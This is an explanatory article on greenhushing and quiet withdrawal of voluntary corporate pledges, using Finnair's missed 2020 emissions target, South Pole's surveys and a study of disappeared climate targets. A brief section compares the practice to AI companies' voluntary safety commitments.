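# Greenhushing and the quiet retreat from public commitments

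## Public pledges and the ways companies leave them

A voluntary pledge is a public promise that the law does not require a company to make. Companies have pledged, for example, to cut their greenhouse gas emissions and to test artificial intelligence models for dangers before releasing them. Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*, counted about 1,000 large companies listed in the United States that had set emission targets by 2024. A company can usually leave such a pledge, often without having to tell anyone. It may stop talking about the pledge, reword it, or leave it out of the next annual report, sometimes while continuing the work behind it.

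### Finnair's 2020 target

The Finnish airline Finnair had a target of cutting its carbon dioxide emissions per revenue tonne-kilometre by 17% between 2013 and 2020. (A revenue tonne-kilometre is one tonne of paying passengers or cargo carried one kilometre.) The target heads the table of non-financial indicators in Finnair's *Key Figures, Report of the Board of Directors and Financial Statements* for 2017. By the end of that year, four years into the seven-year period, the airline had achieved a 9.4% cut, a little over half the target.

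Progress then stopped, and emissions per RTK rose slightly, from 780 grams in 2017 to 785 in 2019. Finnair's *Sustainability Report 2019*, published in February 2020, called the target "unreachable". The reduction since 2013 was 8.8%, and Finnair expected it to reach 12–13% by the end of 2020. The company blamed its fast growth and a change in the schedule for new aircraft.

In March 2020 Finnair pledged to halve its net emissions from 2019 levels by the end of 2025 and to become carbon neutral by 2045 at the latest. Both goals appear in the indicator table of Finnair's *Annual Report 2020*, marked "New". The 17% target from the 2017 table does not, and the pages on strategy and environmental performance don't mention it either. Finnair nevertheless wrote in the report that its sustainability targets "will remain unchanged despite the COVID-19 pandemic", which was true of the March goals.

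Finnair published its 2020 figure without comparing it with the old target, but readers could still work out the result. The airline's percentages imply a 2013 level of about 861 grams per RTK and a target of about 715. The 2020 figure was 949 grams, some 10% above the 2013 level, largely because the pandemic had emptied its planes.

Finnair had warned that it would miss the target, but it never reported the final result or said that the target was over. It isn't clear that anyone meant to hide the miss, which most people would have forgiven in 2020; a new strategy may simply have brought a new table with it. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* uses the case as an example of a disappeared target, meaning one whose outcome the company never reports. It also cites a study in which about three in ten companies with 2020 targets had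 dropped them in the same way.

### What a climate target contains

Aldy and colleagues count a statement as a measurable target only if it is forward-looking and gives the type of target, an amount and a target year. Most targets also need a base year, the year from which the company measures the change. Finnair's old target, to cut carbon dioxide per RTK by 17% from 2013 levels by 2020, had all of these. Changing any one of them changes the promise, even if the headline number stays the same.

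An absolute target limits a company's total emissions, while an intensity target limits emissions per unit of output. A growing company can therefore meet an intensity target while emitting more every year. Between 2017 and 2019 Finnair's emissions per RTK hardly changed, but its total emissions from jet fuel rose by 23%, from 2.9 to nearly 3.6 million tonnes, because it flew more. In 2020 its total emissions from flying fell by 67.7%, but emissions per RTK rose by about a fifth. Finnair blurred the difference in 2017 by describing the goal in its running text as a 17% cut in carbon dioxide emissions, without the words "per RTK".

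A target also has a scope. Scope 1 covers emissions from things the company owns or controls, such as an airline's engines. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity and heat it buys, and scope 3 covers all other emissions along its chain of suppliers and customers. For 2019, Finnair reported about 3.57 million tonnes in scope 1, 13,000 in scope 2 and 771,000 in scope 3. Nearly all of the scope 3 emissions came from producing and transporting jet fuel. A promise to eliminate scope 2 emissions would have sounded good but covered only 0.3% of the total. The scope 3 figure is incomplete because Finnair could not estimate the emissions from in-flight food or its cargo trucks.

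Net zero means that a company removes as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as it still emits. Companies use the phrase alongside "carbon neutral", and Aldy and colleagues separate the two by the role of offsets, which are credits a company buys for emission cuts or removals made elsewhere. Carbon neutrality relies on offsets, while net zero emphasizes first cutting the company's own emissions as far as possible. Aldy and colleagues suspect that the distinction matters more for image than for what companies do.

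CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, collects companies' climate data by questionnaire, and most academic research on corporate targets relies on its data. Companies can decline to answer, or can answer and keep the answers private. Among the US-listed companies whose targets Aldy and colleagues could trace in 2023, 58% had targets that appeared only in the companies' own documents and not in CDP's data. A target's absence from CDP is therefore weak evidence that the company has dropped it. In June 2026 CDP announced that it was splitting into a charity and a commercial business majority-owned by the private equity firm Permira.

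The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) lists corporate climate targets and checks them against emission paths that fit the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty that aims to hold warming well below 2°C. A company can commit to the process before it has a target, as Finnair did when it gave itself two years to set one. A company that leaves SBTi's list may therefore have abandoned an approved target or never produced one.

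### The counterparts in AI

AI developers have made similar voluntary public promises, though usually with fewer numbers. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test new models for dangers before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and to develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images. More companies signed later. The signatories intended the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The commitments had no base year and almost no figures, which makes it much harder to show that a company has fallen short.

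The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are more definite. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined afterwards. Each signatory promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework is a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities an AI developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. The company names a threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and tests its models against it. If a model comes close, the company tightens security and restricts the model's use.

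METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed at the end of 2025. Nine set conditions for halting the deployment of a model, eight set conditions for halting its development, and all twelve contained provisions for updating the policy. An AI company that rewrites its policy is therefore usually using a right it reserved, and the edit alone breaks no promise. It matters what the new wording requires and whether the company pointed out the change.

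These frameworks are no longer purely voluntary in California, where Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. Each developer still decides much of what its framework contains.

### Did conduct change, and did the company say so?

Ways of leaving a pledge differ in whether the company changed its conduct and whether it told the public. People tend to confuse these, because a company that keeps working toward its pledge in silence looks the same from outside as one that has silently stopped.

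Greenhushing is when a company continues its environmental goals or work but deliberately says little or nothing about them. In an open withdrawal, the company publicly abandons or weakens its pledge. Air New Zealand did this in July 2024, when it announced that it was dropping its 2030 emissions target.

When a company retreats without saying so, the type of retreat depends on what happens to the pledge's text. In a quiet withdrawal, the company ends the pledge without announcing that it has done so. In a quiet weakening, it changes the text so that the pledge requires less, without drawing attention to the change. In a breach, it leaves the text as it was but fails to do what it promised. The table applies all five terms to an imaginary retailer that has promised to halve its emissions by 2030.

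| Form | Did conduct change? | Did the company say so? | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhushing | No | No, it stops talking about the work | Goes on cutting emissions but takes the target out of its advertising |
| Quiet withdrawal | Usually, sooner or later | No | Leaves the target out of next year's report without comment |
| Quiet weakening | Perhaps not yet | No | Changes "will halve" to "aims to halve" on its website |
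| Open withdrawal | Usually | Yes | Announces that it is giving up the target, and why |
| Breach | Yes, or it never matched the promise | Not necessarily | Leaves the target on its website while emissions rise |

The conduct column contains hedges because companies often change the wording of a pledge before they change what they do. A retailer that now only "aims" to halve its emissions may behave as before for years. The new wording gives it room to do less later, when few people will remember the original.

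Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by the end of 2025, but METR counted only twelve published policies, ten months after the deadline. Unless METR overlooked some documents, eight signatories had probably breached their commitment to publish a policy, and the text they signed had not changed. Other pledges have conditions that make them hard to breach. The power company Constellation Energy promises carbon-free generation by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements", a condition that Aldy and colleagues quote from its 2024 report. If policy support ends, Constellation can miss the date without breaking its pledge.

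Greenhushing companies do more for the environment than they say, the opposite of greenwashing, which means claiming more environmental virtue than the facts support. According to Monash Lens' *Greenhushing*, many Australian firms hold a carbon-neutral certificate but do not advertise it, partly because few customers ask and partly because the firms fear that critics will accuse them of greenwashing. The certificate gives outsiders some reason to believe that the firms' environmental work continues. Without such a record, nobody can check a company's claim that it is just being modest.

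Disclosure is also a matter of degree. A press release clearly counts. A paragraph on page 20 of a sustainability report, where Finnair conceded that it would miss its target, counts for less because few people will have seen it. To show that a pledge's wording has changed, an outsider needs a baseline text, which is a dated, saved copy of the pledge to compare with later versions. Some companies publish a changelog, a list of what they changed between versions of a document, but the company decides what to include and may leave things out.

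### Two hard cases

Finnair's new goals of 2020 are hard to place in this scheme because they promised more but may also have been a retreat. The new 50% cut was larger than the earlier 17% cut, and it applied to total net emissions, so growth could no longer make the result look better. But goals due in 2025 and 2045 replaced one due in 2020, and the base year moved from 2013 to 2019, which left the stalled years out of the measurement. Finnair could also count offsets toward the net target.

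It is sensible to judge these pledges separately. Finnair missed the old target, after giving a warning, and then quietly withdrew it. Setting new goals with their own timelines did not change that result. The study of 2020 targets described by Columbia News Service similarly counts a goal as disappeared if the company postpones it. That may be harsh on a company that replaces a weak target with a strong one years before the deadline, but it seems fair once the deadline has arrived. Finnair could have withdrawn the target openly by adding a line to the 2020 table that gave the result against 2013 and noted that the target had ended.

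A stricter replacement target doesn't necessarily last either. Finnair's mid-term goal is again an intensity target, validated by SBTi, to cut emissions per revenue tonne-kilometre (RTK) by 34.5% between 2023 and 2033. Finnair's *Our targets and commitments* sets out both this goal and a net-zero date of 2050. Finnair estimates that meeting the 2033 goal would cut absolute emissions by about 13%. That is far less than the 50% cut promised in 2020, although the two can't be compared exactly because their base years and measures differ.

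The other hard case is a company that deletes a page listing its promises but says, when asked, that it still keeps them, as Anthropic did in 2025 with a page on the White House commitments. If the reply is true, the company's conduct has not changed and this is the AI equivalent of greenhushing; if it is false, the company has quietly withdrawn and then denied it. The deletion and the reply show only what the company says, so telling the two apart requires evidence of its conduct, such as test results or an outside evaluator's account of what access the company gave.

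In either case, deleting the published list makes the company's commitments less specific. The statement "we still stand by our commitments" commits it to much less than the list's exact wording did. If nobody has saved that wording, the company can later decide for itself what the commitments were.

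## Silence about climate work that continues

Companies kept quiet about their environmental work long before "greenhushing" became a popular word. In 2007 Bob Langert, then vice president of sustainability at McDonald's, replied in a blog post to a report on the "sins" of greenwashing. He agreed that environmental marketing carried risks, but thought many companies avoided the subject because they expected only criticism. He called this "greenmuting", as Grist, an American environmental magazine, recounted in 2023. The journalist Joel Makower gave greenmuting a chapter in a 2008 book, and returned to it years later in an article for Trellis on whether companies now say too little.

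The word "greenhushing" dates from 2008 at the latest, when a writer named Martens used it in the title of an article on a Danish communications website. A group of tourism researchers later measured the practice, but the word remained obscure until 2022, when the Swiss climate consultancy South Pole used it in a report that newspapers covered.

### Holiday cottages in the Peak District

*Greenhushing* (Font, Elgammal and Lamond, 2016) examines the 31 accommodation businesses in England's Peak District National Park that held an Environmental Quality Mark certificate in 2014. The researchers knew of no earlier investigation of greenhushing. Most of the businesses were small, such as farms with a few holiday cottages, though one was a 23-bedroom hotel. To earn the certificate, owners describe in their own words what they do about matters such as energy, waste and local supplies. An auditor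 then visits to check, and an independent panel decides whether to award it. This gave the researchers a fairly reliable record of what each business did, separate from its advertising, which most research on corporate silence lacks.

The audits contained 1,389 statements about sustainability, an average of 45 per business. Font and colleagues looked for each one on the business's website and found 407, or 29%. Five-star businesses mentioned 40% of their actions, four-star businesses 27% and three-star businesses 12%. These groups are small, because the study covered only 31 businesses.

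When businesses did mention a practice on their websites, they often gave a different reason for it than they had given the auditor. Half of the audit statements described some benefit to guests, and the share on the websites was 15 percentage points higher. An owner might tell the auditor that walks from the front door save car journeys, but tell guests that they are convenient. Only one of the 31 websites mentioned climate change, even though several businesses had put real effort into car-free holidays, with electric bikes, food stores and public transport directions.

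Eight owners and managers explained in long interviews why they said little about their environmental work. Some believed that people on holiday don't care about the environment, and others thought the subject would drive guests away. Several worried that guests would take "green" to mean lower quality, for instance by assuming that eco-friendly products clean less thoroughly. One business did not talk about its carbon footprint because its guests were paying a lot of money and it did not want to restrict their stay. Many of the owners resented having to be so discreet. They worried about customers and hardly mentioned regulators or lawsuits, which are prominent in later discussions of greenhushing.

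The missing 71% is not all evidence of deliberate concealment. Some information that auditors want, such as the results of a biodiversity survey, doesn't interest most guests, and Font and colleagues wondered whether some owners thought their practices too ordinary to mention. The count also leaves out leaflets, notices in the rooms and conversation at breakfast. Only the eight interviews provide evidence about motive.

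These businesses, however, had more reason than most to talk about their work. The park authority had stopped subsidising the certificate, so most of those that kept it were enthusiasts paying for it themselves, and the audit asked how they told customers about their work. Less committed businesses may well mention an even smaller share of what they do, though they probably also do less.

Eun-Hee Kim and Thomas Lyon had described a related practice a year earlier, in a 2015 paper on American electric utilities called *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*. A company "brownwashes" when it understates its environmental performance, whereas a greenhushing company may publish accurate figures but not draw attention to them. More recently, Nieto-Garcia, Acuti and Khan (2025) returned to hospitality with research on hotels in the United Kingdom. *‘Greenhushing’ is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying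 their environmental wins* warns that greenhushing could be as dangerous as greenwashing.

### South Pole's surveys

Much of the press coverage of greenhushing goes back to South Pole, a company that advises businesses on climate strategy and develops projects that produce carbon credits for use as offsets. South Pole (2025) calls itself "the world's leading carbon asset developer and climate consultancy". It benefits when companies want to make public climate claims, so it has a commercial reason to treat their silence as a problem. An outside research firm, Sapio, collected the data for the 2022 and 2024 reports, which gives some protection against bias in the answers but doesn't prevent imprecise descriptions of them.

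For South Pole's *Net Zero and Beyond* (2022), Sapio surveyed 1,220 organisations online that August. Nearly all had more than 1,000 employees, and in each one the person in charge of sustainability or social responsibility answered the questions. South Pole acknowledged that such a sample could not represent companies in general. Of these organisations, 87% had a net zero target, compared with 7% of the 68,000 companies in South Pole's own database. News reports highlighted the finding that 23% did not plan to publicise their science-based targets, meaning targets in line with what climate science requires.

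South Pole was inconsistent about what that 23% meant. In different parts of its report, it said the companies were declining to publicise their targets, their progress, or their achievements beyond the minimum. Its press release, *Going green, then going dark* (2022), describes them in one place as a quarter of all the companies surveyed and in another as a quarter of those with science-based targets.

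According to a note at the foot of the release, the companies reported their own targets, which SBTi had not necessarily approved. SBTi requires a company with an approved target to list it publicly and disclose its progress every year. By "not publicising", South Pole meant only that a company did not actively promote its goals. A company could therefore appear on SBTi's public list, publish its emissions every year and still count among the silent quarter.

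*Destination Zero* (Kähkönen, Hagbrink and colleagues, 2024) reported larger numbers than the previous survey, based on answers collected from 1,400 companies in 12 countries in 2023. It concluded that greenhushing was "the new normal". The main percentages describe different groups.

| Figure | Share of whom | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | All respondents | Communicating climate targets had become harder |
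| 58% | Respondents who found it harder | They were reducing external communication |
| 70% | Publicly listed companies in the sample | They were greenhushing |
| 70% | Companies with a net zero date of 2030 or earlier | They were reducing communication |

Readers have often taken the 58% as a share of the whole sample. The New Statesman wrote that 44% of companies found communication harder and that "a further 58 per cent" planned to say less, which adds up to 102%. As a share of the 44%, the 58% comes to about 357 companies, or a quarter of the sample.

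South Pole's press release, *Survey finds most companies going quiet on green goals* (2024), makes this less clear by giving the 58% as a share of companies that found communication "as or more difficult than before". That wider group was about 68% of the sample, so roughly 39% of all respondents would have been cutting back. The release also describes these companies as "planning to decrease" their communication, while the report describes them as already doing so. The figures don't support, on either reading, the statement in the report's introduction that a majority of surveyed companies were decreasing their climate communications.

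In *Destination Zero*, the 70% figure applies to listed companies that admitted to communicating less. When Grist cited the figure in January 2024, it reported that some 70% of sustainability-minded companies around the world were deliberately hiding their climate goals. A company can communicate less without hiding anything, for example by issuing six press releases a year instead of ten.

The 70% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report even as a share of listed companies. Listed companies made up 64% of the sample, or about 896 companies, and 70% of those is 627. That is more than the number of greenhushing companies in the entire sample implied by the 58%, on either reading of that figure. Both figures can be right only if many companies that found communication *easier* were also cutting it back. It seems more likely that the 70% covers only listed companies that had found communication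 difficult. Kähkönen and colleagues explain their figure of 86% for food and beverage companies in the same way.

The surveys also provide little evidence that silence was spreading. The share of companies with no plans to publicise their science-based targets fell from 23% in the earlier survey to 18% in the later one, though the fall may not mean much because the mix of countries changed. Among American respondents, 60% were communicating more about climate.

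### Was the work continuing?

Silence counts as greenhushing only if the climate work continues, and South Pole relied on respondents' own reports that it did. In the 2023 data, 76% of respondents said they had increased their net zero budgets, and 81% of those with a target believed they were on track. If these answers are accurate, most of the quiet companies were still doing climate work. The group with the most ambitious target dates was both cutting communication and raising budgets more than any other group.

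Kähkönen and colleagues noticed that some of the survey answers are hard to believe. 37% of companies gave a net zero date of 2024 or earlier, at most about a year away. Most of the oil and gas companies claimed to have science-based targets when SBTi was refusing commitments from most of that industry. Of all respondents, 87% had set a science-based target or intended to, while SBTi had approved targets for just over 2,000 companies worldwide. Respondents who overstated their targets may also have overstated their progress.

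In *Greenhushing persists worldwide*, South Pole manager Groot Bruinderink (2024) offered a less flattering explanation for some of the silence, writing that many Dutch companies had set early targets that were now close to their deadlines and hard to meet. These companies had stopped talking about the targets and were considering much later dates or no science-based targets at all. They were beginning to withdraw quietly, but in South Pole's survey they would give the same answer as companies that were cutting emissions on schedule and preferred not to boast.

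Font and colleagues call the two kinds of company "silent brown" and "silent green" firms. Telling them apart requires audits like those done in the Peak District.

South Pole's 2025 report covered only the financial sector, with 350 banks, asset managers, insurers and pension funds in 13 countries. Cserna and Koliaï (2025) summarise the results in *Is your net zero strategy keeping you competitive?* They report that 53% of the institutions were increasing their communication about net zero, while 27% were making more conservative claims to limit legal and reputational risk. The second figure was higher in the United Kingdom (43%) and the United States (33%). The earlier surveys covered many industries, so these results can't show that companies in general had started talking again. They do show that institutions can communicate more about climate while making more cautious claims.

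Published documents also suggest that claims are becoming less bold. The Transition Pathway Initiative, which assesses companies' climate policies, reviewed banks' policies in 2025. Its *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* reports that about 95% of the banks' scores had not changed in a year. Among the banks that had updated their policies, most had weakened their disclosures, and some had replaced words such as "commitment" and "target" with "ambition" and "aspiration". If those banks did not point out the changes, this is quiet weakening, which a survey respondent might describe as making more conservative claims.

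### NewClimate Institute's objection

NewClimate Institute, a German climate research organisation, doubts that greenhushing is a trend. Its paper *Greenhushing: An Emerging Trend or Sign of Less Greenwashing*, written after March 2024, reported no sign of it in the institute's detailed reviews of more than 70 corporate climate strategies since 2022. The reviews did find that companies including Nestlé, Danone, Nike, Stellantis and Volvo Group had withdrawn carbon neutrality claims they could not support.

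Danone, for example, stopped calling individual brands such as Evian carbon neutral. Over the same period, it promised to cut methane emissions from fresh milk by 30% by 2030, a goal outsiders can check. Volvo Group dropped neutrality claims for individual factories and published measures and targets for its scope 3 emissions, which include the exhaust from the trucks it sells. NewClimate concluded that these changes gave the public better information and removed some misleading slogans.

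Austin Whitman, who ran Climate Neutral, a nonprofit that certifies climate pledges, told Grist that companies that had been misleading people should worry about litigation, regulation and consumers, and "they should shut up about it".

A company that takes "carbon neutral" off its bottles has reduced its climate communication, and its sustainability manager could truthfully say so in South Pole's survey. If the claim rested on doubtful offsets, the company has stopped greenwashing, but the surveys group it with companies that hide sound work. South Pole also sells the kind of credits that such claims rest on, and in *Destination Zero* it reported with little alarm that 67% of respondents thought carbon- and climate-neutral claims were fit for purpose.

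NewClimate also criticized the surveys for lacking an agreed definition of greenhushing and any independent check on the answers. Both criticisms are fair, but NewClimate's own finding depends heavily on its definition too. It defined greenhushing as backsliding from transparent, well-supported communication in a company's climate strategy, which is narrower than saying little about work that continues. Under this definition, a company could stop advertising its climate work, drop it from the chief executive's speeches and tell its sales staff not to bring it up without counting as greenhushing, as long as its strategy document stayed clear and complete.

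NewClimate's sample is also limited to very large companies. By its own estimate, the 51 in its main 2024 review accounted for 12% of global emissions in 2022. A later retrospective, NewClimate Institute's *Behind the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* (2026), counts 55 major companies across four editions, so the figure of more than 70 presumably includes some related studies. Investors, journalists and campaigners read these companies' reports every year, so the companies would find it hard to go silent. The sample is therefore weak evidence about a business with 1,000 employees, and even weaker evidence about a farm with four cottages.

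NewClimate also has a stake in the debate, since it campaigns for stricter rules on climate claims. It attributes the retreat from carbon neutrality partly to tighter regulation, which South Pole's respondents blamed for their silence. Both may be describing the same event, because a new rule can lead one company to delete a false claim and another to delete a true one that its lawyers would rather not have to prove.

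### What companies still publish

Counts from 2025 and 2026 show that most of the largest companies still publish a climate target, which suggests that greenhushing has not generally meant concealing targets. The Conference Board, an American business research group, found that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed a climate target. The *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* found that 64% of the listed companies it tracks have a net zero target. The two figures differ partly because a company that has promised only to cut its emissions by 30% has a climate target but not a net zero target.

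Both counts cover very large companies. In the database of 77,000 companies that South Pole used for *Destination Zero*, only 8% had a net zero target. The rest were not greenhushing about net zero, because they had no target to keep quiet about.

Having a published target is also an easy test to pass. The counts don't show whether a company mentions its target outside its annual report, or whether it has weakened the wording since the year before. The total can stay stable while some companies drop their targets and others add new ones. A company may also publish a target and never report the outcome, as Finnair did.

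The counts limit how complete the silence can be. At most 16% of S&P 500 companies disclosed no target, and some of those never had one. If a quarter of the index had cut back its climate communication, as about a quarter of South Pole's respondents may have done, at least a third of those quieter companies would still have disclosed a target. This estimate is rough because the two groups of companies are not the same, and nobody seems to have tracked both promotion and formal reports for a single group. But it fits South Pole's own explanation of what "not publicising" meant in 2022.

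Jason Jay, an academic whom the World Economic Forum (2022) quoted soon after South Pole's first findings, concluded that disclosure norms at large listed firms reduce the effect of greenhushing. Investors can usually look up such a company's target, but customers who rely on advertisements may never hear of it, and neither may competitors who would have felt some pressure to match it.

Website changes fall somewhere between promotion and formal disclosure. The asset managers BlackRock and Vanguard removed references to climate goals from their websites in 2022 and 2023, according to a Washington Post report cited by Grist. Grist discussed the removals in the context of a Republican backlash against "woke investing", and Whitman thought asset managers were more exposed to it than consumer brands. Clients may look first at an asset manager's website, so deleting a goal there matters more than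 cancelling an advertisement, even if the goal remains in a regulatory filing.

Few small private businesses publish a sustainability report or answer CDP's questionnaire, so the public often can't find elsewhere what they leave off their websites. In the Peak District, the full record was in the certifier's audit files. A guest choosing a cottage could see, at most, the certificate and about three in ten of the actions the owner had taken to earn it.

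## Climate targets that vanish before their deadline

Finnair was one of 320 companies that set an emission target for 2020 and then stopped reporting on it to CDP without giving a result. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, published by Jiang, Kim and Lu in *Nature Climate Change* in January 2025, traced what became of the 2020 targets of 1,041 companies. They chose 2020 because it was the first year when many corporate targets fell due.

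### How the study classified targets

In its annual questionnaire, CDP asks companies whether they have an active emission target, what type it is, which emissions it covers and how much of it they have completed. Jiang and colleagues followed the answers over about a decade, up to the 2021 questionnaire, which covered the 2020 financial year. They kept only targets that covered at least 80% of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions and ran for more than three years from base year to target year.

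These filters removed goals too small to matter much. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (2023), an earlier working paper by the same researchers, gives the example of Korean Air Lines. The airline had a target covering 5% of its emissions, which it left out of its sustainability reports, and another covering 94%, which it included. Only the larger one entered the sample. The remaining targets covered an average of 98% of the companies' emissions, and the average promised cut was 24%. The companies' combined scope 1 emissions were 2.5 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2020, about 5% of the world total.

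| Outcome | What the company told CDP | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | Progress of 100%, or a status of "achieved", in its last answer about the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Failed | Target still unmet in the 2021 questionnaire | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | Target unmet in its last answer, which came before 2021 | 320 | 30.7% |

Many companies had more than one target. Jiang and colleagues put a company in the "failed" group if it failed any of them, and in the "disappeared" group only if it had neither failed nor achieved another. A company that met one target and dropped another therefore counts as a success. They also left out companies that stopped answering CDP altogether, reasoning that a merger or similar event was the probable cause. This is reasonable, but it would also exclude a company that left CDP to avoid reporting a missed target. The true number of companies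 that dropped a target may therefore be higher than 320.

The count could also be too high. Jiang and colleagues read the sustainability reports of the failed companies but not those of the 320, because they had to collect the reports by hand. Some of the 320 may have published their results in those reports. Many of the companies that Aldy and colleagues traced had similarly published targets that they never reported to CDP.

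### Abandoned targets and replaced ones

Jiang and colleagues believe that the 320 are a mixture. Some companies silently removed a target, perhaps after realising that they would probably miss it, while others replaced it with a more ambitious target for a later year. The working paper gives Finnair as an example of the first group and Hyundai Motor as an example of the second. Hyundai told CDP in 2018 that it had brought its target into line with the South Korean government's goals and the Paris Agreement, and it moved the target year to 2030 and 2050.

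Hyundai explained the change, at least to readers of its CDP answers, so it did not withdraw the target quietly. Finnair, which set new goals in 2020, fits both descriptions. Nobody outside the research team can sort the other companies this way because the team's data agreement with CDP prevents it from naming companies whose targets disappeared, Lu told Columbia News Service.

The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% of the 320 companies, or about 48, dropped their targets in 2020. The rest had already stopped reporting on their targets by then.

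The evidence on these companies' efforts to cut emissions is mixed. Jiang and colleagues compared cuts from measures such as energy efficiency and renewable power, excluding changes caused by higher or lower output. Companies whose targets disappeared did about as well on this measure as those that achieved their targets, but they had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. In the working paper, they assumed steady progress, with a company halfway to its target at the midpoint. Companies whose targets disappeared were about nine percentage points more likely to be behind that schedule than companies that achieved theirs, and the gap was almost the same for companies that missed theirs.

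The researchers also split the disappeared companies into "leaders", which had cut emissions faster than the median for their industry, and "laggards", which had not. Of the 286 included in the working paper's stock-market test, 177 (62%) were leaders. A company that wanted to hide poor environmental work would more likely be a laggard, so this supports the view that many of the 320 had not given up on cutting emissions.

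### How many would have missed

Most of the companies whose targets disappeared kept reporting their emissions to CDP, so Jiang and colleagues could still check some of the targets. For companies with absolute targets, they compared reported 2020 emissions with the promised level and found that 63.2% would have missed. According to Columbia News Service, the check covered 117 companies, so about 74 would have missed their targets and 43 would have met them.

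This is consistent with the finding that most companies whose targets disappeared were leaders, because a growing manufacturer can improve its efficiency faster than its competitors and still miss an absolute target.

If the 63.2% held for all 320 companies, about 202 would have missed their targets. Adding the 88 known failures gives 290 out of 1,041, or about 28%, more than three times the 8.5% in the original count. The table shows how much the failure rate depends on what one assumes about the companies nobody could check.

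| Assumption about the 320 disappeared companies | Total misses | Share of 1,041 |
|---|---|---|
| None missed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Only the 74 that the check identified missed | 162 | 15.6% |
| 63.2% missed | 290 | 27.9% |
| All missed except the 43 that passed the check | 365 | 35.1% |

The 28% is an extrapolation from 117 companies to 320, and the other 203 may well differ. Many of them had intensity targets, which the researchers couldn't check because they didn't know each company's output. The pandemic probably made absolute targets easier to meet in 2020, because companies that produced less also emitted less. It could have made intensity targets harder to meet, as it did for Finnair. But intensity targets are easier for a growing company to meet, and most of these companies had been growing before 2020. It isn't obvious which effect was larger.

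Not every miss in this calculation is a failure in the usual sense, either. A company that replaced its target in 2017 with a stricter one for 2030 had no reason to aim for the old figure in 2020, and might have met the old target if it had kept it. So 28% is a rough estimate of how many companies ended 2020 with emissions above the level they had once promised, and it shouldn't replace 8.5% as the failure rate.

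The disappearances can also mislead anyone who sees only the reported results. Of the 721 companies that reported an outcome, 88% had achieved their targets, but those successful companies made up only 61% of all the companies that had set one. Lu told Columbia News Service that this is the problem with selective disclosure, since the companies that report their progress may be the ones doing better.

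### Who heard about the results

A company can report a missed target to CDP without many people finding out. CDP gave the 2020 results to investors who subscribe to its data on 11 October 2021, and few members of the public would have looked them up. Jiang and colleagues therefore checked whether companies and journalists had mentioned the outcomes elsewhere.

The researchers found 2020 sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 acknowledged the miss in those reports, 16 of them in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". InterContinental Hotels Group, for example, wrote that "we did not achieve our target" after a 10.2% increase. The other ten of the 26 left readers to compare the target with the result. The remaining 52 companies had told CDP about a miss but did not acknowledge it in their own reports, and some wrote about their targets for 2030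 or 2050 instead.

Twelve companies issued press releases about the outcome of a 2020 target, and all twelve had met theirs. News organisations covered 48 of the 633 successes and three of the 88 failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. All three had admitted the miss in their sustainability reports, so reporters seem to have relied on companies to disclose failures. The researchers found no coverage of the targets that disappeared.

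Journalists rarely covered successes either, reporting on about 8% of them compared with 3% of failures. The count also depends on the keywords used in the search. With the working paper's shorter list, the researchers found only 14 news items about successes. With the longer list, they found considerably more about successes but no more about failures.

The finding that disappearances got no coverage at all is less secure. Jiang and colleagues searched headlines in two news databases for words about the environment, words about targets, and words about success or failure, such as "achieve", "miss" and "short of". Their published list doesn't include "drop", "scrap" or "abandon". They also excluded headlines containing a future year such as 2030, which might well appear in a headline about a company that had swapped its 2020 target for a later one. The search could therefore have missed some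 stories about dropped targets, though it would be surprising if there had been many, because reporters have no event to write about when a target vanishes from a questionnaire.

Jiang and colleagues think this lack of awareness helps explain why they found no significant penalty for missing a target, although companies had benefited from announcing one.

### Industries and media attention

Targets disappeared most often among energy companies, at 11 of 28, or 39%. Only two energy companies reported a failure. Among makers of materials such as steel, cement and chemicals, 35% of targets disappeared and 14% failed, the highest failure rate of any sector. Targets disappeared least often in health care and finance, at 24% each. These sectors emit relatively little, and about 71% of their companies achieved their targets.

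A low failure rate can be misleading where many targets have disappeared. None of the 51 real estate companies reported a failure, but targets disappeared at 16. Among utilities, two companies failed to meet their targets, while targets disappeared at 18. Earlier research found that few utilities were falling behind on their targets, but Jiang and colleagues point out that the high rate of disappearance makes this less reassuring. Across all sectors, targets disappeared at 34% of companies in high-emission industries and 25% of those in low-emission ones, perhaps because emissions from blast furnaces are harder to cut than emissions from offices.

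The researchers also compared countries by press freedom, dividing them at the median Freedom House score. Targets disappeared at 29% of companies in the countries with a freer press and 34% in the others. The failure rate was also lower in the countries with a freer press, at 6% against 12%. When the researchers instead divided companies by how much news coverage their greenhouse gas emissions had received between 2017 and 2019, targets disappeared at 30% of companies with more coverage and 32% of those with less. Chance could easily produce a gap that small in groups of about 500.

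Jiang and colleagues suggest that these patterns may reflect the value of outside monitoring. In support of this, companies reported success more often where the press was freer and when they had more news coverage. But the figures don't show that attention made companies more candid about failure. Among companies that did not report success, the share whose targets disappeared without an admission of failure was 82% in countries with a freer press and 74% elsewhere. That share was also higher among companies with more news coverage.

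### More disappearances under disclosure rules

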